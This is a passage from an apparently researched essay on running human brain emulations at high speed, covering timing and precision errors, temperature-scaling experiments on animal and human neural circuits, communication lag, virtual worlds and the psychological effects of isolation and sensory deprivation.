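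Lower precision could damage learning while leaving ordinary thought almost intact. A common 16-bit format stores about three decimal digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.001. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 1 and should gain 0.0001 each time an experience is repeated. The computer rounds every gain away, so after 10,000 repetitions the strength is still 1 when it should be 2. The emulation could fail to learn from small, repeated experiences even though it still learned from dramatic events, and its conversation on the first day might seem normal. Storing the learning variables at higher precision avoids the problem but takes more memory.

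Late messages cause larger timing errors the faster an emulation runs. If the network stalls for 10 microseconds at biological speed, the delay is a tenth of a time step and hardly matters. At a thousandfold speed-up, the same stall lasts 10 milliseconds of model time. Suppose a spike should arrive 5 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, which would strengthen the synapse under the common learning rule. The stall makes it arrive 5 milliseconds after the neuron fires, which weakens the synapse instead. If busy parts of the network stall more often than quiet ones, these errors will affect some connections repeatedly and won't average out.

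Engineers can prevent this by making every processor wait for the late message. The run would take longer, but no simulated time would pass during the wait, so the emulated person wouldn't notice it. The risk arises when operators set a fixed speed and let the simulation continue without the missing spikes.

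## What happens when living neural circuits are warmed or cooled

Changing a neuron's temperature is the nearest biological equivalent to changing an emulation's speed. Neurons run faster when warmed and slower when cooled, usually by less than fourfold, and some processes change more than others. Within a moderate temperature range, many circuits keep their pattern of activity but run through it at a different pace. Circuits often fail when the timing of their parts diverges too much, and an emulation could fail in the same way if engineers sped up only some of it.

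### Why heat speeds up some processes more than others

Biologists measure the effect of temperature with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when it gets 10 degrees Celsius warmer. If a process has rate r₁ at temperature T₁ and rate r₂ at temperature T₂, then

Q10 = (r₂/r₁)^(10/(T₂ − T₁))

A Q10 of 1 means temperature makes no difference. Many processes in neurons have a Q10 between 1.3 and 4, though some channels that animals use to sense heat have values of 50 or more.

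Warming could not bring any animal close to a thousandfold speed-up, because a process with a Q10 of 2 would have to become 100 degrees warmer. The table shows how much different processes would diverge if a brain could survive that. Three of the Q10s are from mammals and appear in a review by Banerjee, Egger and Long (2021), *Using focal cooling to link neural dynamics and behavior*. The Q10 for the potassium current is from crabs and comes from *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* by Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010).

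| Process | Q10 | Speed-up after 100 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes travelling along nerve fibres | 1.3 | 14 |
| The rise and fall of a single spike | about 2 | about 1,000 |
| Shut-off of a potassium current | 3.8 | about 600,000 |
| A slow voltage rhythm in the brainstem | about 4 | about 1,000,000 |

Each spike would occur over a thousand times sooner but reach the next neuron only 14 times sooner. Real experiments change the temperature by one to about twenty degrees, so the mismatches are much smaller.

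### A crab's stomach rhythm

A cluster of about 30 neurons drives the muscles of a crab's stomach and keeps working after researchers remove it from the animal. In the cluster's faster rhythm, three groups of neurons fire one after another, and the sequence repeats roughly once a second.

Tang and colleagues gradually warmed seven of these preparations from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second, a Q10 of 2.3. Yet each group of neurons still started and stopped firing at almost exactly the same point in the cycle. When the team stretched the recordings to the same length, the voltage traces from different temperatures nearly coincided.

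The parts of these neurons didn't all speed up equally. Over 16 degrees of warming, the measured Q10s imply that the potassium current in the table switched on about 6 times faster and shut off about 8 times faster, while the rhythm ran only 4 times faster. The potassium current delays a neuron's recovery after other neurons have inhibited it, and a different current hastens that recovery. The two currents sped up by similar amounts, so their effects roughly cancelled out. Natural selection would tend to favour such a balance, since a crab in shallow water can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single summer day.

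The balance is hard to achieve by chance. Tang and colleagues built 1,270 model neurons that had different mixtures of currents but all fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C. They then cooled the models to as low as 7 °C, using a Q10 of 2 for the opening and closing of every channel. About 40% of the models either stopped bursting at some temperature or burst faster as they cooled.

This result is consistent with the scaling argument. The team slowed only the opening and closing of the channels, all by the same factor. The maximum strength of each current stayed the same, so the voltage could still change as quickly as before while the channels lagged behind it. If everything had slowed equally, all 1,270 models would have kept their pattern.

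Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) make the same point about living neurons in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* If every process had the same Q10, warming would preserve the pattern, but even modest differences in Q10 quickly change the processes' relative speeds. Warming by 10 degrees raises the rate of a process with a Q10 of 2.5 by 25% relative to one with a Q10 of 2, and warming by 20 degrees raises it by 56%.

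At high enough temperatures the crab's rhythm breaks down. In one preparation at 31 °C, one group of neurons stopped firing, another almost stopped, and the third fired continuously. The normal rhythm returned when the researchers cooled the preparation to 11 °C. Preparations that had behaved alike at moderate temperatures broke down in different ways because their neurons contained different mixtures of channels, so their earlier behaviour was of little use in predicting how each would fail. Two emulations could likewise behave alike at low speed but fail differently at high speed if parts of their hardware speed up unequally, so low-speed tests might not predict their high-speed behaviour.

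The limit can also change. After the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012, crabs from water 6 to 8 degrees warmer than normal kept their rhythm up to 35 °C, where it ran at almost 7 cycles a second, and lost it at 36 or 37 °C. Months in warm water had somehow adjusted their neurons, and an emulation could reproduce that adjustment only if its model included the processes responsible.

Some crabs tolerate temperature changes less well. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023) reports that in the Asian shore crab the timing of the three groups shifts as the animal warms, and that the rhythm slows down again at 28 °C. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* (2024), Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues disturbed the balance in the original species by blocking the current that speeds up recovery. The neurons then fired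 at different points in the cycle, and warming at first slowed the rhythm.

### Slowing down a song

A male zebra finch sings a phrase lasting half a second to a second, and its timing varies by only about 1% between performances. Long and Fee investigated which part of the brain sets this timing in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway* (2008). They fitted ten finches with a small electric device that cooled HVC, a cluster of neurons on each side of the forebrain. Many HVC neurons fire a single brief burst at one moment in the phrase, one after another like falling dominoes.

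Cooling HVC made every bird sing more slowly, lengthening the phrase by 17 to 45%, but the notes sounded almost the same. The song stretched by about 2.8% for each degree of cooling. Sounds within a syllable stretched about as much as the whole phrase, and the silent gaps stretched slightly more. When Long and Fee cooled RA, the next cluster along the pathway, by 10 degrees, its neurons' spontaneous firing slowed by a factor of 2.5, but the song kept its normal timing.

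A stretch of 2.8% per degree corresponds to a Q10 of about 1.3, the same as for spikes travelling along nerve fibres. Banerjee and colleagues cite later evidence that the spikes' travel time largely determines the song's pace. If so, the song may have stretched evenly because its timing depends mostly on one kind of delay. The experiment doesn't show that all the processes in HVC slowed by the same factor.

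Long and Fee also cooled HVC on only one side of the brain, in four birds. The birds sang normal notes at an intermediate speed, though some parts of the song stretched much more than others. The two sides evidently kept correcting each other's timing during each phrase. If they had synchronised only at its start, they would have been more than a syllable apart by the end, and the song would have been severely disrupted. A living brain can therefore cope with some difference in speed between its parts, at least when they exchange signals often enough.

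A male finch's brain also warms naturally, by up to a degree when a female appears, and his song gets about 3% faster. *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* (2012) tracked both changes over the first few minutes of courtship. Songs a male began almost immediately were still slow, but he sang faster a couple of minutes later, when his brain was warmer.

### When one part falls behind

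*Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* (2013) reports the effects of increasing the mismatch by cooling HVC in seven male canaries. The song stretched smoothly for the first 5 degrees of cooling, but further cooling broke many of the longer syllables into shorter pieces.

*A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* (2015) offers an explanation. The song depends on a loop in which HVC sends signals to other parts of the brain and receives signals back. In the model, cooling makes the bursts in HVC last longer and start late, while the rest of the loop keeps its normal pace. The combined signal no longer produces one long breath, so the syllable splits.

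A part of the brain that runs at the wrong speed can also change an animal's behavior without causing an obvious fault. Singing mice in Central America produce long songs made of many separate notes. Banerjee and colleagues found that cooling part of the motor cortex lengthened the song but not the individual notes. They explain this with a model in which one circuit sets the song's duration and another produces the notes. In the model, cooling both circuits equally slows the song without changing the number of notes. Cooling only the duration circuit adds notes, and cooling only the note-producing circuit reduces their number. The cooled mice's songs still sounded like real songs, even though the relation between the two circuits had changed.

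Surgeons have also cooled small areas of the brain's surface in awake patients, by about 6 to 8 degrees, during operations in which the patients counted or recited the days of the week. Cooling a region that includes Broca's area, which helps to organise speech, made the patients speak more slowly. Cooling the primary motor cortex made their speech less clear. Slowing part of the human brain can thus change the pace of a behaviour or damage its quality, depending on the region.

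Crabs provide a direct comparison between warming a whole system and warming part of it. Besides its fast stomach rhythm, the crab has another, about ten times slower, that moves the teeth inside its stomach. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (Powell, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) found that the two rhythms sped up together between 7 and 23 °C and stayed coordinated. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* (2022) describes heating only the cluster of neurons that produces the rhythms while keeping the clusters upstream of it cool. The slow rhythm no longer sped up, and at 13 °C and above, the neuron that moves the teeth forward was active for a smaller share of each cycle.

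The upstream clusters supply neuromodulators, and *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* (2015) reports that extra neuromodulatory input can restore a rhythm that has broken down in the heat.

### Hot brains

A fast emulation corresponds to a warm brain, but most of these experiments used cooling. Heating is more dangerous, and Banerjee and colleagues note that it can cause seizures or lasting damage. Its effects on neurons may also be more complicated than those of cooling.

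*TRPV3 channel activity helps cortical neurons stay active during fever* (2025) describes experiments that warmed neurons from the cortex of young mice from 30 °C to a fever temperature of 39 °C. Some neurons stopped firing and others started, in nearly equal numbers, while a third group stayed active throughout. Overall activity therefore remained stable, although the set of active neurons changed. Researchers check average firing rates in fast simulations of cortex, but such a check could miss this kind of change. The change might matter a great deal to a person whose memories depend on particular neurons.

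### Rats and people judging time

The striatum, deep in the brain, helps animals choose actions and judge how much time has passed. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, found that activity there ran faster when rats judged an interval long and slower when they judged it short. This was only a correlation, so some of the same researchers later changed the temperature of the striatum to see whether the rats' judgements would change.

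In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues first recorded from anaesthetised rats and confirmed that patterns of activity in the striatum stretched when it was cool and shrank when it was warm. They then worked with rats that had learned to listen to two tones and go to one of two ports, depending on whether the gap was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds.

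Cooling the striatum by 2.7 or 5.1 degrees made all eleven rats choose "short" more often, and the colder setting had the larger effect. Six of the rats had a device that could also warm the striatum by about 1.5 degrees, and warming made them choose "long" more often. The effect was clearest for gaps close to 1.5 seconds. If the striatum's activity serves as a clock, a cooled striatum has gone through less of its usual pattern when the second tone sounds, so the gap seems shorter.

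The rats followed similar paths at every temperature, and on average they moved slightly more slowly whether the striatum was warmer or cooler than normal. Changing the speed of this one region therefore altered their judgement of time without speeding up or slowing down their movements to match.

Experiments on people are less precise, because researchers usually warm or cool the whole body. Hines, Poulter and colleagues (2023) review several in *Frequency matters*. In one, Hancock used a heated helmet to raise people's head temperature by 0.8 degrees and asked them to say when 41 seconds had passed. They waited 40 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds in a control condition. In another, Baddeley asked divers to count to a minute before and after a cold dive. After it, they were 1.3 degrees cooler and took about 70 seconds instead of 64.

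These results fit the idea that heat speeds up a clock in the brain, so that a warm person reaches the expected number of ticks too early. But the sizes of the effects don't agree well. Baddeley's averages imply a Q10 of about 2, which is ordinary for a process in a neuron. Hancock's 41-second test implies nearly 6, and his test with a 1-second interval implies about 2.5. Measurements this small are noisy, but a single chemical clock should have roughly the same Q10 in every test.

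Stress or excitement may account for part of the difference. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019) put 27 men in a hot tub for up to an hour and asked them to reproduce a one-second interval they had learned beforehand. The men's intervals became shorter as their bodies warmed. In a separate task, they made decisions faster and made more mistakes. Their hearts also beat faster, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of heat from that of arousal. Hines and colleagues point out that heart rate predicted the divers' counting less well than temperature did, which suggests that arousal isn't the whole explanation.

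In all these experiments, the brain's clock changed speed but the tones, the stopwatch and the rest of the outside world didn't. If every part of an emulation and its simulated stopwatch changed speed by the same factor, there would be no such mismatch.

### Brains that change their own speed

A pianist can play a familiar piece faster or slower without a change in brain temperature. *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves with speed* (2018) compares this ability to changing the playback speed of a film. When neurons go through the same sequence of activity at different speeds, neuroscientists call it temporal scaling.

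*Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* (2025) describes an experiment with monkeys that had learned to produce an interval of either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds, depending on the colour of a signal. Neurons in the frontal cortex went through similar patterns in both cases, but took almost twice as long for the longer interval. Neurons in the thalamus, which sends signals to the cortex, instead fired steadily at a level that depended on the colour. This steady input seems to set the speed of the cortical network. *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* (2022) describes an artificial network in which a steady input also changes the speed.

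Not every neuron's activity speeds up or slows down with behavior. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) reports recordings from 4,467 neurons in the frontal cortex of 45 mice that had to time their licks. Stretching or compressing the recordings to a common length made the activity of 68% of the neurons significantly more consistent from trial to trial. The rest showed no such improvement, yet the mice could still lick earlier or later.

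This is evidence that the same pattern of brain activity can work at more than one speed. It is weaker evidence about a fast emulation, because the basic processes in and between neurons don't speed up when an animal acts sooner. Spikes last just as long, synapses take just as long to respond, and hormones act at their usual pace. The brain reaches the same states sooner by changing how its neurons drive one another, and it can do this only over a limited range of speeds.

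### What this means for a program

The largest speed-up in these experiments is a few doublings of a crab's stomach rhythm, while a thousandfold speed-up is almost exactly ten doublings. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours and mostly measured rhythms, songs and simple choices, so we can't infer from them whether a person would stay sane at that speed. They are useful for understanding how circuits fail. Heat speeds up different processes by different amounts, and circuits broke down as those differences grew or when researchers warmed or cooled only one part.

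A uniformly scaled program has no such differences, so the crab's breakdown at 31 °C doesn't suggest that one would fail at high speed, but it does raise concern about an emulation whose engineers speed up the electrical signals and not the hormones or learning. In the warmed crabs that kept their rhythm, each process the researchers measured had a speed-up within a factor of about two of the rhythm's. Hormones left on wall-clock time would lag by a factor of a thousand, and no brain has evolved to cope with a mismatch that large.

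Smaller mismatches are more likely in practice, and some would take time to show. Suppose an analogue chip runs the neurons exactly a thousand times faster than biological ones, while a separate computer calculates the hormones and runs only 900 times faster. Over a few seconds of model time the difference would hardly matter. But hormones such as cortisol rise and fall once a day, and after five days of model time the hormone cycle would be twelve hours behind the simulated day. The emulation would have its morning hormones in the evening, unless simulated daylight reset the cycle as real daylight does in people. Five days of model time pass in about seven minutes, so an operator who watched only the first minute would see nothing wrong.

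## A fast mind in a slow world: delays in sensing, acting and talking

A person running a thousand times faster than everyone else couldn't chat with them or steer an ordinary machine by watching it move. In experiments, short delays make people slower and clumsier, though they partly adapt within an hour. For a fast emulation, loneliness looks like a bigger danger than delays, and the remedies for it either are expensive or give up most of the speed.

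### How slow the world would be

When two people talk, the gap between one speaker and the next is usually about 200 milliseconds. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, that gap lasts more than three minutes of model time. Other everyday delays grow in the same way:

| Event | Real time | Model time at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Message to a computer 5,000 km away and back | 50 milliseconds | 50 seconds |
| Gap between speakers | 200 milliseconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
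| Cup falling from a table | 390 milliseconds | 6 minutes 30 seconds |
| Spoken sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Office program starting up | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Friend answering a text message | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |

For an emulation, texting a friend who runs at normal speed would feel like writing letters in the days of the mail coach. People kept up friendships that way, but they also had neighbours they could talk to without delay.

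Computers would seem slow too. A 3-gigahertz processor completes 3 billion cycles in a real second but only 3 million in a simulated one, fewer than the 1981 IBM PC completed in a real second. A modern chip does far more in each cycle, and the emulation could use thousands of chips at once, but a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one would still seem very slow.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. When a friend drops a teacup, the fast mind watches it fall for several hours, with time to read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Bostrom exaggerates a little, since a fall from table height would last just over an hour for the fast mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thought such a mind might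 cope partly by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

### The argument about going mad

In 2011 a post on an internet forum imagined an artificial brain, modelled on the human cortex and raised in a virtual childhood, that discovers it can think a million times faster than people. It lives through a year every 30 seconds. Compiling a simple program takes that whole year, and its virtual room is dark because no graphics processor can draw 60 million frames a second. The post concluded that such a brain would be hopeless at engineering but a formidable writer, because it could finish a book every half minute and influence billions of people through its books.

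One reader replied that they could confidently predict only that they would go mad in that position. They would wait a month for somebody to finish a sentence. They would be unable to move, because no body could keep up, and would have less stimulation than any hermit. Exchanging messages with a million people at once might give them enough to read, but each person would take weeks or months to answer. The reader compared this to years of solitary confinement.

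The author agreed that a significant fraction of ordinary people would go mad, but not everyone. Some people happily write alone for days, and a few choose to live alone for years. The reader answered that even monks hear other people speak.

The reader argued that nothing with human thought processes could keep them for long at such a speed. The author replied that speed changes the mind's environment but not its thinking. He compared changing speed to stepping through a portal into a world where time flows differently. At ordinary speed, the mind could meet people in a detailed virtual world. At a thousand times that speed, it could meet other fast minds in something like a simple video game, and at a million times, it would have only text.

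The scaling argument supports his view about thinking, but it doesn't resolve the reader's worry about solitary confinement, because a prisoner's neurons also run at normal speed. Willing hermits are also weak evidence, because they choose to live alone and can usually stop.

Many of the practical complaints are less serious at a thousandfold speed-up. A sentence that takes a month at a millionfold takes 50 minutes, and a program that takes a year to compile is ready in about eight hours, so the emulation could sleep while it compiles. Another reader calculated that a millionfold mind with a fast connection could download an illustrated book in under an hour, which becomes a few seconds at a thousandfold. Reading, writing and studying would be possible, but talking to ordinary people would still be painfully slow.

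### Thinking fast while experiments run slowly

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, discusses a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon where two people can live for a year while a day passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for this 365-fold speed-up. A researcher inside can't order a missing part or replace a dead hard drive, and could easily waste the year on the wrong approach because nobody outside can point out the mistake. Even with an internet connection, a web page that normally loads in a second would seem to take more than six minutes.

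Gwern relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about jobs in which only one part gets faster. If a share p of the work speeds up by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for thinking and one for growing cells in a laboratory. At a thousandfold speed-up, the thinking takes less than seven hours, but growing the cells still takes a month, so the whole project goes only about ten times faster. The emulated researcher experiences nine months of thinking and then 83 years of waiting for the cells.

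Gwern doesn't expect an emulation to wait idly through those 83 years. It could work on something else, or slow itself to ordinary speed if it had nothing to do. But to stay busy all the time, it would need about 112 such projects and as many laboratories to run them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has used a similar point against forecasts of explosive progress. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he argues that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes.

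Computer work suits a fast mind better. One participant in the forum argument imagined a mind that wanted to improve some shared software. It would find waiting for volunteers to review each change maddening, so it could copy the software, rewrite it alone and release the finished version moments later. The reader who feared that such a mind would go insane asked how many programmers would want to spend months doing that in a solitary cell.

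### What delay does to people

Experiments can test the effects of lag directly, though mostly with delays under a second. In *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, Bohland, Ocampo and colleagues (2026) had 38 adults speak while listening to themselves through headphones. When their voices arrived 200 milliseconds late, they read sentences at 3.8 syllables a second instead of 4.7. The chance of making at least one mistake rose by 44 percentage points for sentences and by 31 points for strings of three nonsense syllables.

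The team also replaced the voice with noise that rose and fell in the same rhythm. Delaying this noise didn't slow people down or significantly increase their errors. Most of the trouble therefore came from hearing actual speech late, and other delayed signals might do much less harm.

A fast emulation would have this problem even over distances too short for us to notice a delay. Sound takes half a millisecond to travel the roughly 17 centimetres from a person's mouth to their ear. An emulation speaking through a human-sized robot at a thousandfold speed-up would experience a half-second delay in hearing itself. That might be less disruptive than a shorter delay, since some earlier experiments that Bohland and colleagues review tested delays of up to 400 milliseconds and found the worst effects at 200. Engineers could avoid the problem by sending the voice signal straight to the simulated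 ears.

Observers might mistake the effects of lag on an emulation for illness. In *Delayed auditory feedback simulates features of nonfluent primary progressive aphasia* (2014), healthy older people read aloud while hearing their own voices 50 or 200 milliseconds late. The delay slowed their speech, though not to the pace of patients with a degenerative brain disease that damages speech. Both groups' errors were mostly repeated or mispronounced sounds. An operator who heard an emulation stumble like this should check the audio connection before concluding that its mind was failing.

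People differ in how badly hearing their own speech with a delay affects them. One explanation is that the delay draws too much of their attention to their own voices. *Group and individual variability in speech production networks during delayed auditory feedback* (2018) cites a study in which speakers made fewer mistakes under a 200-millisecond delay when they spoke faster, though still more than with no delay.

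Delayed visual feedback causes a similar loss of control. In *Visuomotor adaptation to constant and varying delays in a target acquisition task*, Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2025) asked 32 students to click on targets with a mouse. Without added lag, the students took about 15.7 seconds to hit 15 targets. The researchers then made the cursor lag behind the mouse, by a constant 167 milliseconds for one group and by a varying delay that averaged 167 milliseconds for the other. Over the whole period with lag, the constant group averaged 22.6 seconds and the varying group 24.8.

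At first, both groups often overshot the target because they stopped moving only when they saw the cursor arrive. They improved at similar rates, by about five seconds over 32 rounds according to the researchers' fitted curve, but remained slower than they had been without the lag. When the lag ended, they undershot because they had learned to allow for it.

Other experiments have found the same partial recovery. *Effects of prolonged exposure to feedback delay* (2018) reports that 15 people immediately got worse at following a moving target when lag was added, then improved with practice. In *Neglect-Like Effects on Drawing Symmetry* (2018), people reached too far when they saw their movements late, and practice reduced the error but didn't remove it. Older people adapt less well, according to *Age-related decline of online visuomotor adaptation* (2023), which used a 200-millisecond delay.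 Someone scanned at eighty might therefore struggle with a lag that someone scanned younger would learn to handle.

Adaptation also changes when events seem to happen. In *Effect before Cause* (2009), people pressed a button and heard a click after a fixed delay. Once they were used to a delay of 200 milliseconds, a click that came only 25 milliseconds after the press seemed to come before the press. But this adjustment covers only part of a delay. *The Build-Up and Transfer of Sensorimotor Temporal Recalibration Measured via a Synchronization Task* (Sugano, Keetels and Vroomen, 2012) compared people who had experienced delays of about 150 milliseconds with people who had experienced delays of about 50. When both groups then tapped along with a signal, the first group tapped only about 20 milliseconds earlier than the second, a fifth of the difference between the delays.

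The computer that Beech and colleagues used had about 90 milliseconds of lag before they added any. That much lag is typical, and people manage well with it. Engineers could aim to match it for an emulation, which at a thousandfold speed-up would have to see the result of its movement within 90 microseconds of real time.

With much longer delays, the emulation would have to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. If a robot's camera, motors and network take 50 milliseconds to respond, the emulation waits 50 seconds of its own time to see what its hand did. The accelerated chip that ran an electric motor avoided this problem because it only reacted to the motor's current angle. A person could probably learn to work in small steps, but experiments lasting under an hour can't show how years of it would affect anyone's mood.

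### A faster body and a faster world

In a virtual world that keeps pace with its brain, an emulation can walk, cook or play the piano without noticeable lag. To show it 60 pictures per simulated second, the world must produce 60,000 per real second, or one every 17 microseconds. Several processors would have to share the work on each picture to finish it in time, because what the emulation sees next depends on what it has just done, so later pictures can't be started early.

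That takes a lot of computing, but little compared with the brain. Suppose a convincing world with sight, sound and touch needs 100 graphics processors at ordinary speed. At a thousand times that speed it would need about 100,000, plus any required for extra coordination. The brain itself would take 7 to 21 million H100s, so the world would add only about 1% to the hardware. The forum post predicted that faster minds would get cruder worlds, which would be true if they had to share a fixed number of graphics processors. But an operator with enough hardware to run the brain could probably add enough for a convincing world.

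Hanson expects most emulations to work and spend their leisure in virtual places, some of them spectacularly beautiful, but he thinks it will usually cost too much to fill these places with intelligent characters. A virtual world lets an emulation move around and removes most of the waiting, but the emulation might still meet no one there.

For ems that need physical bodies, Hanson proposes making the bodies smaller. If two bodies have the same shape and material, one half the size of the other vibrates twice as fast, and its limbs are easiest to control on a timescale half as long. A kilo-em's natural body would be a millimetre or two tall. The brain's hardware wouldn't fit inside, so the brain would control the body from a distance.

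To a fast mind in a tiny body, gravity would feel about a thousand times weaker. The body would take 19 seconds of model time to fall its own height, so its owner couldn't walk normally, and a breeze might carry it away. Its voice would be far too high for people to hear. It could work on tiny machines at its own pace, but chemical reactions and ordinary people would seem as slow as before. A tiny body gives a fast mind back its sense of control, which answers the reader's complaint about paralysis, but the mind would still be isolated.

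### Fast company

The obvious remedy for solitary confinement is a second fast mind. One participant in the forum argument said that anyone who could build one such brain could build two or three. The reader who feared madness replied that these brains might then have little interest in humans. That could be a problem for humans, and perhaps make the brains less loyal, but with this reply the reader largely gave up the claim that each brain would go mad from being alone.

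With present hardware, company would be the most expensive remedy, because each companion would need millions of processors of its own. A companion wouldn't require a new scan, though, because engineers could run a second copy of the same person. No one knows whether two people with identical memories would be good company for long.

An ordinary chatbot would be a poor substitute unless engineers sped it up too. Even if it wrote 100 words a second, far faster than anyone talks, the emulation would receive only six words per simulated minute.

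Hanson calculates that kilo-ems also have to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which is 100 milliseconds of model time, or half the usual pause between speakers in conversation. A commenter on the forum post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* pointed out that trading computers already face this limit, because prices change so quickly that the machines can usefully communicate only with others within a few kilometres.

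Hanson expects ems to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the next. Even between neighbouring speeds, a 200-millisecond gap in conversation would stretch to 1.6 seconds for the faster speaker, which would be awkward but bearable, at least for a short talk.

### Slowing down to talk

A fast emulation could also interact with ordinary people at their own speed. A programmer could insert pauses into the program, or, as Hanson suggests, the emulation could move to different hardware. If the operator stops the emulation while it waits for an answer, no model time passes, so it experiences no wait. This is by far the cheapest way to deal with lag, and it works when the emulation is waiting for an experiment as well as for a person.

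The price is speed. If an emulation spends a fraction f of its life talking at ordinary speed and the rest running a thousand times faster, its average speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/1,000)

Someone who spends 1% of their time in ordinary conversation, about a quarter of an hour in each simulated day, has an average speed-up of 91. If they spend 10% of their time that way, their average speed-up is less than 10.

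Relationships would also become lopsided. If a woman says good night to her emulated brother and he runs at full speed while she sleeps for eight hours, he lives through about eleven months. She remembers their last conversation clearly, but he may need to look it up. He could pause himself overnight, but then he would lose the extra time that running fast gives him.

He might also be clumsy for a while after switching speeds if he had adapted to a lag at one speed that disappeared at the other. The mouse experiment suggests that he would soon recover, and engineers could avoid the problem by keeping the lag the same in model time.

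Waiting is unlikely to drive an emulation mad if it can slow down or pause whenever it likes. The danger is greatest when somebody else controls its speed. An owner who paid millions of dollars an hour for the hardware might be reluctant to leave it idle so that the emulation could slow down to chat with a friend. The owner might also go to lunch and leave the emulation running with nothing to do, forgetting that it would experience the break as weeks.

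## What isolation and sensory deprivation do to people

Long isolation harms some people badly and leaves others almost untouched. In experiments in the 1950s, students who spent days with very little to see, hear or touch began to hallucinate and couldn't think clearly. Prisoners in solitary confinement have more psychiatric symptoms, on average, than other prisoners. But a few volunteers have spent well over a year in a sealed chamber or a cave and come out apparently well. These studies are the best human evidence about how a fast emulation might respond to having little input or company. They are much less relevant to an emulation with a convincing virtual world and companions running at its own speed.

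### Taking away sensation

In 1951, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began paying students to lie on a soft bed in a small soundproofed room. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs covered the students' forearms and hands. Bexton, Heron and Scott published results in 1954. According to Orne and Scheibe's summary in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects* (1964), the students had vivid visual images, couldn't concentrate, lost track of time and place, and did worse on tests of thinking. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, also reported childish emotional reactions and altered brain waves.

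Time's *Twilight of the Brain* described a student who saw giant false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another who felt pellets from a small rocket ship hit his arm. Some students stayed for six days with short breaks for meals, while others gave up after one. The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students left the room, but headaches and clumsy handwriting sometimes lasted another day.

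In his McGill thesis, *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, Doane (1955) proposed that normal perception depends on a continual supply of varied input. He pointed to cataract patients with bandaged eyes. Some became delirious within a few nights, older patients more often than younger ones. He also pointed to amputees, more than 90% of whom still feel the missing limb. An emulation might likewise lack only some kinds of input. If engineers gave it eyes and ears but no legs, it might feel phantom legs even if it had plenty to look at.

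According to *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (2026), a lack of input can also reorganise connections between neurons and upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. In an emulation with plasticity, isolation might therefore destabilise the network as well as cause a mental breakdown.

### How much was expectation?

Orne and Scheibe suspected that students' expectations partly shaped what they felt in such experiments. They left 20 male students alone, one at a time, for four hours in a well-lit room with a desk, comfortable chairs, a sandwich and some optional sums. The students could hear traffic and birds.

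An experimenter in a white coat took medical histories from half of the students beside a tray of emergency drugs, asked them to sign a legal release, and pointed out a red alarm button. The other half learned that they were a control group and could knock on the window to get out. The students with the alarm button grew restless, and some saw the walls waver or had spells when they couldn't think. They showed more of the expected effects than the control group on 13 of 14 measures taken from deprivation research. Only six of those differences were statistically significant, and by a lenient standard, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

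Fear and expectation can therefore produce mild versions of these symptoms without any deprivation. Orne and Scheibe hadn't tested deprivation itself, so they didn't conclude that the McGill results were imaginary. But their result suggests that an emulation might find isolation harder to bear if years of reading had convinced it that minds like its own go mad when left alone.

*Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, a later study, separated the effects of deprivation from those of being alone. Volunteers reported more psychosis-like experiences under near-total deprivation than in ordinary seclusion, and seclusion itself made no significant difference. They could tell which condition they were in, so expectation may have played a part. But *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* found that suggestible people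 weren't especially affected. The best predictor was how prone someone already was to hallucinations, followed by anxiety.

Longer deprivation seems to make people more suggestible. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* reports this effect in experiments lasting up to seven days, and notes that some early funding came from sponsors who wanted to understand brainwashing. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience seven days in about ten minutes, so an unscrupulous owner could quickly use isolation to make it more obedient.

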